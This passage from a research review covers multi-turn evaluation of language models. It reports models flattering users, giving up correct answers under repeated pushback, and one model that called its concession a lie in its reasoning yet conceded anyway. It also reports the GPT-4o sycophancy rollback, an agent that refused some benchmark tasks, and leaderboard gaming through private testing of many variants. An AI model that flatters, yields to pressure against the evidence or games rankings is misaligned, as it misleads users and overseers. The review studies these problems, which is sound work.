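Tone may have been one of them. Arena later had a language model label the tone of replies, and found that "very positive" replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When Arena adjusted the ranking for tone and emoji as well as formatting, the experimental Maverick was among the models that fell. Neutral replies lost to very negative ones slightly more often than they beat them, perhaps because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun. Like the formatting studies, this analysis is observational. It also measures cheerfulness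 rather than flattery, since a cheerful reply can still tell users that they are wrong.

Developers can also test many versions privately and release the one that scores best. Replying to critics, Arena estimated that this adds about 11 points to the score with 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. This is a good answer to the concern that the best-scoring version was just lucky, but new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from a lasting preference among voters.

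Arena also argued that any sizeable gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Maverick episode, unless pleasing voters counts as an improvement.

### Guessing instead of asking

An eager model also answers when it would be better to ask what the user means. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a question about "football" that doesn't specify the sport. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning and answered.

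Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is how developers collect preferences, one reply at a time. Annotators, the people who label training data, may favor a guess because it looks like a complete answer, while they can't see the answer that a clarifying question would have led to. Zhang and colleagues present this as speculation and did not measure what annotators prefer.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) measured how often models do things that establish shared understanding, such as asking a clarifying question. Models did this less often after preference training, with an average drop of 7.0% for one common method. The drop fits the suspicion about annotators but doesn't show why they made their choices.

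Zhang and colleagues judged each reply by what happened a turn later. They used questions to which different people had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted. If the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied to it and the model then answered. The researchers preferred the reply that eventually gave the most users the answer they wanted. If a clarifying question and a direct answer tied, they chose the direct answer, which discouraged needless questions.

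They tested this on three small models and scored the results with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missing ones. Further training on ordinary single-turn preferences barely changed Llama 3's score, from 31.5 to 30.9, while training on the delayed labels raised it to 36.5. Across the three models, delayed labels beat single-turn ones by 4.4 to 5.6 points.

This comparison shows that single-turn preferences are a poor guide to which questions are useful. It doesn't directly test whether those preferences favour guesses over questions, because the models always asked a question and the labels only indicated which one was best.

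In another experiment, the model could either ask a clarifying question or answer. With delayed labels, the Llama 2 version asked 56% of the time instead of 12%, and its score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. But its decisions about when to ask matched human judgements of whether a question was ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. The simulated users may also have been more patient with repeated questions than real people would be. On the other hand, the experiment stopped after one clarification, so it did not measure how an early wrong guess can damage the rest of a long conversation.

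Waiting longer before voting might not make an arena favour models that ask clarifying questions. Imagine ten people asking about "football", six of whom mean the American game. One model guesses American football and satisfies those six at once. Another asks which sport they mean and satisfies all ten a turn later. If each person votes after seeing both conversations to the end, the six have no reason to prefer the model that made them wait. The guessing model wins 60% of the votes, which gives it a 70-point lead in Bradley-Terry ratings. Zhang and colleagues' method instead counts the users each model satisfies, so the model that asks wins by ten to six.

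### Flattery and the vote

Flattery is harder to measure than headings, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether the user's claims were sound and how much each reply agreed with them. In 12,759 Chatbot Arena comparisons where the user had made a claim, the winning reply was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in 51.8%.

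Some of that preference for agreement was reasonable. Voters favoured agreement when the user's factual claim was correct, and they tended to reject replies that wrongly disputed a valid claim. The cases more relevant to flattery are those where a reply went along with a claim it should have challenged. Only the winning reply did this in 10.9% of comparisons, and only the losing reply in 8.8%. So when exactly one of the two replies made this mistake, that reply won about 55% of the time.

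That advantage is small and uncertain. Three language models were used as judges, and their judgments about which replies were at fault matched only moderately, although by all three models' ratings the winning replies were more agreeable overall.

The effect was much stronger than average when users made unsound claims about morality or their dealings with other people. In those conversations, the more agreeable reply won more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. But when users were wrong and seemed open to correction, the less agreeable reply won slightly more often, by 3.5 points. Voters may reward flattery mainly when they come for support.

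The result also depends on who votes and how. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, with annotators from five countries, the overall margin was only 1.5 points, and for unsound moral claims it was −2.3. A general human preference for flattery would not easily explain such a difference.

Even where voters reward flattery, their votes may not be the main reason models flatter people. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

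The earlier stage that taught the models to follow instructions may have used text from models shaped by human ratings, so preferences could have influenced them indirectly. Results from three small models also don't rule out a larger effect in commercial products, where ratings can carry more weight, as they may have done in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. But in Yang and colleagues' data, the largest late increase came after preference training, from a final stage that rewarded the model OLMo 3 for answers a program could check. Its score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in that stage.

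## What happens when a task unfolds over many turns

Many people start with a rough request and fill in the details as they go. Laban and colleagues measured how this affects a model's work. They mostly used tasks whose answers a program can check, so their results don't depend on voters' preferences.

Laban and colleagues give the example of a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Since eight melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. Suppose the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate and the target in later messages, and mentions the melting last. A model that answers before the last message will calculate 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours, which is reasonable given the information so far. After the last message, it has to discard that answer and solve the problem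 again. The researchers call a model *lost in conversation* when it takes a wrong turn early on and doesn't recover.

### Splitting up an instruction

The researchers took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks for six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. They used a language model to split each instruction into pieces, then checked and edited the results. The first piece gives the overall goal, and each later piece adds one detail.

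In most of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it chose a piece of the instruction that suited the conversation and rephrased it. The model being tested was not warned that details would arrive late. Whenever a reply contained an attempted answer, the benchmark's usual method scored it. The conversation ended when the model got the answer right or the user had nothing left to add. A model could therefore make several attempts in a conversation but only one when it received the whole instruction, which should have made the conversations easier.

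Splitting an instruction might also lose information or make the wording harder to follow. To check, the researchers gave the models all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list.

The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each format, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations. With the bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the drop in conversation. There, every model did worse on every task, losing 39% of its score on average. The paper's headline figures are 90% for the whole instruction and 65% in conversation, but its detailed results show a steeper fall. On the four tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, scores average about 84% for the whole instruction and 49% in conversation. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before replying, lost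 about as much as the others.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces, given in separate turns, was enough to make results much less consistent.

Translation was an exception. The same two models did about as well when a document arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived whole, because they could translate each new part and add it to the rest. This helps explain why Graf and colleagues found much smaller losses, at most eight points, in TurnWise. Every request in their conversations made sense by itself, so the model never had to combine details from several messages.

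### Aptitude and unreliability

Suppose a model attempts the same instruction $N$ times and receives scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ between 0 and 100. Laban and colleagues calculate three numbers:

$$\bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

$\bar P$ is the average score. $A$ is aptitude, the score that only the best tenth of runs exceed. $U$ is unreliability, the gap between $A$ and the score that only the worst tenth of runs fall below. The researchers then average each number over all the instructions.

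Two models with the same average can be very different to work with. If a model always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, its average is 60, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. A model that solves each of the ten tasks in six runs out of ten also averages 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

The erratic model looks better in a demonstration, because a presenter with a few tries can usually get a good run on any task, while the steady model still fails the same four tasks. In production, a company also has to deal with the bad runs. It can learn not to give the steady model those four tasks, but it has to check every result from the erratic model.

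In the experiment, giving models the instruction over a conversation instead of all at once lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Models that had been the most consistent on single messages were about as unreliable as the others in conversation.

The formulas exaggerate this contrast when an answer can only be right or wrong. If a model goes from succeeding in all ten runs to succeeding in three, its aptitude stays at 100, because the run at the 90th percentile still succeeds, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The small fall in aptitude therefore means that models could still do most of the tasks some of the time. The average is more informative for someone deciding whether to rely on a model.

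Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. With whole instructions, lowering it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation, unreliability stayed at around 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change everything that comes after it.

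### Answering too soon

Laban and colleagues also grouped the coding and arithmetic conversations by when the model first tried to answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher in the last group than in the first. In the other four tasks, models usually tried to answer straight away, so this comparison wasn't possible.

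These figures don't prove that answering early caused the failures. Models may answer later on certain kinds of problems, and those problems may be easier once the model has all the details.

Comparing runs by reply length is fairer because it compares the same model on the same instruction. The fifth of runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. Shorter replies went with better results on every task except calling software tools. A model that is already confused may write more, so long replies could be a symptom of poor performance as well as a cause. Still, people voting in arenas tended to choose longer answers, even though longer answers went with worse results in these runs.

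Early attempts also seem to affect later ones. Correct programs were 27% longer on average when they came from a conversation than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Laban and colleagues attribute this to models building on their old drafts instead of discarding assumptions that turned out to be wrong.

The figures on early answers are the closest this experiment comes to supporting the claim that short tests favour eager models. A test that ends after one reply would miss the later harm from a premature answer. But the figures compare conversations rather than models, so they don't show that the models most inclined to answer early are also those whose performance drops most in long use.

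### When the user changes course

The models in that experiment are now old, and its simulated users only added details. Real users also correct themselves and move on to related tasks. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer models on all three kinds of change. In the paper's example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York might reveal a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch from finding a restaurant to booking a table.

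Marking such conversations is difficult because the right answer keeps changing. Tack and colleagues solved this by building each conversation backwards from an existing benchmark question. They invented plausible earlier requests and wrong details for the user to correct, and arranged them so that the user's last message always led to the original question. They could then mark the final reply with the benchmark's answer key. In the main test, each kind of change happened twice, in conversations of up to seven turns.

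On school arithmetic, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5%, and all nine models lost between 16 and 22 points. GPT-5.5 fell less on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 86% to 80%. That sample had only 50 bugs, so the drop represents three bugs.

Most of the arithmetic loss came from switching tasks. When users only revealed details gradually, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0%, three points below its score on single messages. It scored 97.0% when they only revised details and 87.5% when they only switched tasks. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after two revealed details but only 82% after two switches. The model could do the arithmetic, so in many of the failures it had probably lost track of the question.

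Changing conversations seem to lower scores more on harder tasks. Database questions in one of the benchmarks come with an optional hint that supplies specialist knowledge. Without the hint, GPT-5.5's score fell by 3.6% on single messages and by 9.0% in changing conversations.

GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 had scored 72%, 84% and 56% on the software bugs, but all three scored zero in changing conversations. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT-5.1, reached the limit of 100 tool calls per turn and timed out, so the zeros don't mean that the models had forgotten how to program. Fewer than 4 calls in 100 ran or edited code, and the rest searched or read files.

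GPT-5.1 solved 50% of the bugs when users only revealed details and 62% when they only revised them, but it solved none when the user switched tasks. The researchers had doubled the call limit for two models that often ran out, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and these solved 72% and 76%. More calls might have helped the other three as well. A company with a spending limit could run into the same problem, so the failure matters in practice, but it is weak evidence of how well those models fix bugs.

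Newer models can still lose much of their accuracy when a task's details arrive gradually, even though GPT-5.5 lost only three points. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 of Laban and colleagues' tasks. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% when the details came in one message to 55.4% when they came over several turns.

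The two studies differ in ways that could explain the gap. Tack and colleagues' users held back details for only two later messages, while Chen and colleagues split each instruction completely and included some small models. Some of the loss may also come from the test itself. On database queries in conversation, five of the eight models scored 42% or 43%, although their scores on code ranged from 76% to 99%. The database scores may be so similar because the conversations or the marking contained an obstacle that no model could get past.

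Several recent models' scores barely fell on code. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%. Developers have put a lot of work into coding agents, which may have helped, but the same models' scores still fell sharply on database queries and tool calls.

Chen and colleagues focused on changes that the user suggests and then drops. For example, someone buying four bags might ask whether two would do, then stick with four. The task is unchanged, yet average accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4%. When the user accepted the change instead, accuracy was 49.9%. About 60% of the new errors after a rejected change contained the rejected detail.

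Part of this confusion appears even in a single turn. When one message contained the whole task, the suggested change and its rejection, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 84.2%. Repetition made it worse. In four models that the researchers studied further, four rounds of suggesting and rejecting changes lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for four rounds of harmless clarification.

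### Whether the ranking changes

All of this evidence supports the claim that short tests overstate how well models perform. Studies differ on whether short tests also rank models in the wrong order.

In Laban and colleagues' results, the models ranked in mostly the same order in conversations as they did with whole instructions. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.8, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. But the changes near the top were large enough to affect a buyer's choice. DeepSeek-R1 went from first to fifth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from second to seventh, while GPT-4.1 rose from third to first. Gemini's fall came largely from one task, calling software tools, where its score dropped from 97.8 to 36.3.

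Tack and colleagues found a similar change in ranking with their database questions. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked third of nine models on single messages, with 76%, but last in changing conversations, with 53%.

A model or system can also lose the most points in conversation and still score highest. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* compared seven systems that look up documents before a model answers. HippoRAG2 scored highest on complete questions and lost the most points in conversation, falling from 50.6 to 43.8 on a 100-point scale, but it still finished three points ahead of the runner-up.

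TurnWise shows the same thing with models. The rank correlation between its single-request and conversation scores is 0.98. Graf and colleagues also compared each model's reply in a conversation with its reply to the request by itself. For nine of the ten models, the conversational reply won less than half the time. GPT-5 Chat topped both rankings, but its conversational replies won 40.2% of these comparisons.

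UserSWE is the most direct test of ranking. In it, Wu and colleagues had 11 coding agents work on 72 tasks with a simulated developer. Fifty tasks involve one bug and 22 involve two linked bugs. For each task, they prepared a fixed set of points the simulated developer could mention, including clear and vague descriptions of the problem and right and wrong ideas about its cause.

After every turn, the system runs tests on the agent's code. If the agent has asked a question, the simulated developer answers it. Otherwise the developer reports the most serious remaining problem. The developer's manner changes from turn to turn, at rates that Wu and colleagues estimated from real coding sessions. The developer might open with a vague complaint, then guess the wrong cause, then describe the problem exactly. Every agent working on the same task meets the same sequence of manners.

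One language model wrote each verdict, relying mainly on the tests, and a model from a different company reviewed it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol filled these two roles and were also among the agents being tested. Running the tests every turn and swapping the roles between tasks limited how much either model could favour itself.

Wu and colleagues' main score rewards agents for finishing early. If an agent fixes everything after $k$ turns out of a maximum of $K$, it earns

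$$\frac{K + 1 - k}{K}$$

and if it never succeeds it earns zero. $K$ is 5 for a single bug and 8 for two. An agent that fixes a single bug on the first turn earns 1, on the third turn 0.6, and on the fifth 0.2. A turn in which the agent doesn't change any code counts as half, so asking a question first costs less than a failed attempt.

The table gives the share of tasks solved within a given number of turns by the four agents with the best scores.

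| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns | Length-discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 |

Claude Fable 5.1 led after one turn. Claude Opus 5 led from the second turn to the sixth and tied with GPT-6-Astra at the seventh. GPT-6-Astra, which ranked ninth of the 11 agents after one turn, led after eight.

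The four agents finished very close together, solving between 55 and 59 of the 72 tasks. Of the 55 possible pairs among all 11 agents, only 5 differed reliably in how many tasks they eventually solved, and 5 in how many they solved on the first turn. The length-discounted score separated 17 pairs.

Across all 11 agents, the correlation between their rankings after one turn and after eight is only about 0.15. Noise accounts for some of that, because agents solved between 7 and 23 tasks on the first turn, and a few lucky successes could move an agent several places. For these agents, adding a single follow-up message would have predicted the final order much better, since the correlation between rankings after two turns and after eight is about 0.78.

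The first turn of a UserSWE task is also harder than an ordinary single-turn test, because the opening message may be vague and the second bug in a linked pair comes up only later. Wu and colleagues therefore also ran the top four agents on 42 ordinary single-turn tasks. Fable solved 33, Opus 27, GPT-6-Astra 26 and Grok 25. A buyer would have chosen Fable based on these results, since it had a clear lead, but then found it no better than its rivals after several turns. Fable also refused some UserSWE tasks, and these refusals counted as failures.

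Fable may benefit more than the other agents from the precise wording of benchmark prompts. Its length-discounted score was 0.268 higher on tasks that opened with a precise description than on those that opened with a vague one, the largest gap of any agent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly better with vague openings. The tasks with precise openings were different from those with vague ones, so differences in difficulty could contribute to these gaps.

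UserSWE gives some support to the ranking claim but little evidence for or against the direction claim, because it doesn't measure whether the agents that fell in the ranking were more eager than the ones that rose.

In safety tests too, the model that does best on single messages may not do best in conversations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, tested 13 models that anyone can download on 715 single messages and 100 four-turn conversations, all about risks to teenagers. InternLM2.5-20B did best on the single messages and GLM-4-32B did best in the conversations. The two sets contain different scenarios, so the top model may have changed because of the subject matter rather than the number of turns.

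Even GLM-4-32B often failed when the risk depended on how the conversation had developed. In ten of the conversations, a teenager builds up a relationship with the model and then appeals to loyalty or secrecy, and in six of these the model at least partly helped with something risky. The teenager's messages were the same whatever the model said, so these results can't show whether a better early reply would have changed the outcome.

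### Whether the simulated users are too passive

When a model tells the simulated user that Jay needs three hours, the user gives the next fact without objecting. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that this passivity causes much of the trouble, because a model can treat the lack of an objection as approval. They also defend the early guess, because developers train models to be helpful and people usually prefer a provisional answer to a string of questions.

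The objection is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the losses. Real users often push back, as the developers in Baumann and colleagues' collection did. In UserSWE, simulated developers report what is still broken, and agents solved many more tasks as the conversation went on. But those agents were also receiving new information, and Wu and colleagues didn't test how they would have done with all of it at the start.

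In other respects, the simulated users are unusually easy to work with. They always know what they want, eventually give every detail, and never give up in frustration, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse than their simulated ones. To settle this, researchers would need to have real people do the same tasks both ways, which none of these studies attempted.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They split a model's chance of giving a response $R$ after a conversation $C$ into two factors, summed over everything the user might intend, $I$:

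$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

$P(I \mid C)$ is the chance that the model works out the user's intent, and $P(R \mid I)$ is the chance that it gives the response once it has worked out that intent. In their view, models fail to work out the intent because users leave out important details, and a bigger model can't recover details that aren't there.

Models lack some of the information they need early in a conversation, but by the last turn of Laban and colleagues' conversations, the user has supplied every detail, and models still fail. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the conversation as one complete request and passed only that to the model doing the task. GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5% to 72.6%. The rewriting model had only the conversation and some general rules drawn from a handful of past examples. This confirms that the information is available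 by the last turn, so the models must lack the ability to use it.

### What closes the gap

Starting a new conversation works best in these tests. GPT-4o scored 93.0 on the original instructions, and 90.9 when it received all the pieces together in a fresh message. When the same pieces arrived one at a time, it scored 59.1. Restating them all at the end of that conversation raised the score to 76.6.

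The two restatements contain the same information, but only one follows a conversation full of the model's earlier attempts. The 14-point difference between them roughly measures how much those attempts lower performance. Laban and colleagues therefore advise people whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result.

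Developers can't easily build this into a product, because they don't know which message will be the user's last. Repeating all of the user's previous messages at every turn avoids that problem, but it raised GPT-4o's score only to 65.3.

Tack and colleagues tried a more selective reminder. They added a correct statement of the current request to each message, leaving out details the user had since changed. On database questions with task switches, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% on single messages. The researchers already knew the correct request, whereas a real product would have to infer it from the conversation.

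| Remedy | Model and tasks | Conversation | With the remedy | Single message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate everything at the end (Laban and colleagues) | GPT-4o, four tasks | 59.1 | 76.6 | 93.0 |
| Restate everything at each turn (Laban and colleagues) | GPT-4o, four tasks | 59.1 | 65.3 | 93.0 |
| State the current request at each turn (Tack and colleagues) | GPT-5.5, database questions | 65 | 75 | 80 |
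| Rewrite the conversation as one request (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini, four tasks | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |

Helping a model remember facts does much less. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory tool that stores and retrieves what the user has said, and its average score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. Summaries of the conversation raised it to 54.7%. But repeating the earlier messages nearly eliminated the loss for some of the systems that look up documents, probably because it also improved their searches.

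Developers can also train models on conversations. Chen and colleagues gave one copy of a model the user's current request in a single complete message, and gave a second copy the whole conversation, including any changes the user had rejected or replaced. They then trained the second copy to match the first copy's choice of each next word more closely. Average accuracy in conversation across four open models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. The test used the same kinds of tasks and conversations as the training, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds.

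Graf and colleagues trained an open model, Olmo 3 7B, on 10,000 artificial conversations. The training raised the rate at which its replies in conversation beat its single-request replies from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.7 to 61.4. Adding 20,000 conversations at a later stage, when the model learns from preferences between replies, avoided that drop. The win rate rose from 35.0% to 44.2%, and the MMLU score stayed at 68.0.

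## How agreement and drift build up in long conversations

A model that answers too early can spoil a conversation by sticking to its own wrong guess. A model can also give up a right answer because the user keeps disagreeing. A test that ends with the first reply can't detect the second mistake.

### What counts as sycophancy

When a model changes its answer after an objection, it may be caving in or it may be doing what a good adviser would do. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates the two cases. Take a question whose right answer is $y^*$. Let $\hat y_0$ be the model's first answer and $\hat y_1$ its answer after the user responds. *Unsupported yielding* happens when the model starts out right and then abandons the right answer, although the user has offered no new information. *Rational updating* happens when the model starts out wrong and corrects itself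 once the user supplies relevant evidence. As rates, these are

$$Y = P(\hat y_1 \neq y^* \mid \hat y_0 = y^*,\ \text{pressure only}), \qquad R = P(\hat y_1 = y^* \mid \hat y_0 \neq y^*,\ \text{evidence})$$

A good model has $Y$ near 0 and $R$ near 1. A model that never changes its answer has $Y = 0$ but also $R = 0$, so a test that counts every changed answer as a failure gives it a perfect score.

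Most advice has no answer key, but the same distinction applies. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model replies that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the lead answers only "I need you to take my side", the model should keep its view. If the lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to holding back work, the model should change its view, and refusing would also be a failure.

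A user's first "are you sure?" may be informative, because the user may have information that the model lacks. Repeating the question adds almost nothing, so a model that keeps its answer until the fifth time and then changes it is probably responding to the pressure.

The model can tell the team lead that the situation sounds frustrating without agreeing that the colleague is malicious. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score warmth separately from sycophancy, and a reply that gets the facts right but ignores the lead's distress fails on warmth.

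Unlike sycophancy, drift can happen without pressure from the user. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes *persona drift* as a model's gradual movement away from the personality its developer gave it. A model can also drift from its instructions, for example by switching back to English after a company told it to answer in French. One way to tell drift from sycophancy is to run a second conversation of the same length in which the user expresses no opinion on the issue. If the model's behaviour changes there too, the user's opinion can't be the whole cause.

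Counting changed answers can hide whether a user's objections made a model more or less accurate. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model that abandoned right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones when the user stated a fairly confident opinion. When the user only expressed doubt, the model abandoned wrong answers 17.5 points more often than right ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) found less benefit in doubt, since empty challenges made models drop correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones.

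### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about whether an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, would serve people well. It had results from offline evaluations, which tested the model on prepared prompts before release, results from A/B tests with a small number of users, and the impressions of expert testers who had spent time talking to the model.

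The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style.

The update also added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which users press to rate a single reply. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company described no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

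OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update, but the company launched it because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company clearly saw the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

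In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account that followed, it put more emphasis on what it had failed to measure.

The timing fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. The failure became obvious within days, and some testers had sensed it before launch. A one-turn test asking the model to assess an obviously bad business plan might have caught it. So the episode shows the danger of using the wrong measure as much as that of using a short one. It still supports the direction claim in one important case, because a quick measure of what people liked favoured the more agreeable model, apparently in training and again in the A/B test.

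OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release.

### Up to 25 turns of disagreement

Researchers had already begun to test sycophancy over several turns. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations used to measure the average turn at which a model first departs from the position it should hold and how many times it changes sides. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) concluded that single-step tests detect early signs of sycophancy but miss how it compounds.

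Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, extended the conversations to as many as 25 turns. They used 100 questions that rest on a false assumption and 100 requests for advice that rest on a stereotype. A language model played a user who was certain of the false belief and never conceded. Each turn, this user made a new one-sentence argument in response to the tested model's last reply. A judge, also a language model, scored how firmly each reply held the correct position. The conversation ended if the tested model *collapsed*, meaning it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

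In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal. It still maintained this at the ninth turn, but at the twelfth it agreed with the user. In its written reasoning, the model described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed by a given turn. The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model never stated the correct position.

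| Model | False assumption: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype: turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |

On the stereotype questions, all four models stated the correct position in their first reply, so a single-turn test would have given them all perfect scores. The models ranked in the same order after five turns as after 25. These results strongly support the claim that short tests overstate performance, but they suggest that a five-turn test can rank models about as well as a much longer one.

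The rising numbers don't show that a model's resistance wears down. A cumulative rate can only go up. If a model had the same chance $h$ of collapsing at every turn, the share of conversations in which it had collapsed by turn $T$ would be

$$1 - (1-h)^T$$

If $h$ is 5%, the result is 23% after five turns and 72% after 25, not far from the 25% and 65% for GPT-5.6 Terra on false assumptions.

The collapse rate is more informative when it counts only conversations in which the model has not yet collapsed. After five turns, Claude Sonnet 5 had not collapsed on 58 of the 100 false assumptions. It collapsed on 20 of those 58 (34%) by turn 10, 8 of the remaining 38 (21%) by turn 15, and 2 of the remaining 30 (7%) by turn 20. The risk fell as the conversation went on, probably because the model collapsed early on the questions where it was weakest. A tester who stopped after 15 turns would have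 found 70 of the 74 failures that 25 turns revealed.

The kind of pressure also mattered. After five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 50% of conversations with the responsive user, compared with 20% when the user followed SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts. Emotional appeals were followed by a weaker reply 44.3% of the time, compared with 20% to 26% for other tactics. The simulated user chose its tactics as it went along, so it may have used emotional appeals more often when the model was already wavering.

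Four of the models showed their reasoning. In those models, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues could examine. So the models usually seem to have given in without being persuaded.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, judged the replies and was also one of the models tested, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample. A bigger concern is realism, since few people would argue with a chatbot about traffic lights for 25 turns. Pulipaka and colleagues compare these conversations to a near-continuous cross-examination.

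### Giving way in more ordinary conversations

FIGS uses gentler pressure over five turns. Its simulated users might mention their own experience, repeat a request or push back a little. Of its 500 scenarios, 390 test sycophancy and 110 test warmth. After each conversation, a language model judges whether the tested model failed.

Across eight models, failure rates on the sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6-Astra failed 27.4%. About a third of the failures were severe. These rates are a poor measure of how often the models flatter people in everyday use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, if only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. This selection may also have been unfair to DeepSeek's model, which was one of the eight and failed 42.3%.

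Pulipaka and colleagues report that 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a single-turn version of the test would have missed them. This doesn't prove that sycophancy builds up, because four of the five replies in each conversation come after the first, and an even spread would already put 80% of failures there. The most common failure was giving in to pressure after taking a position, which can't happen in a first reply.

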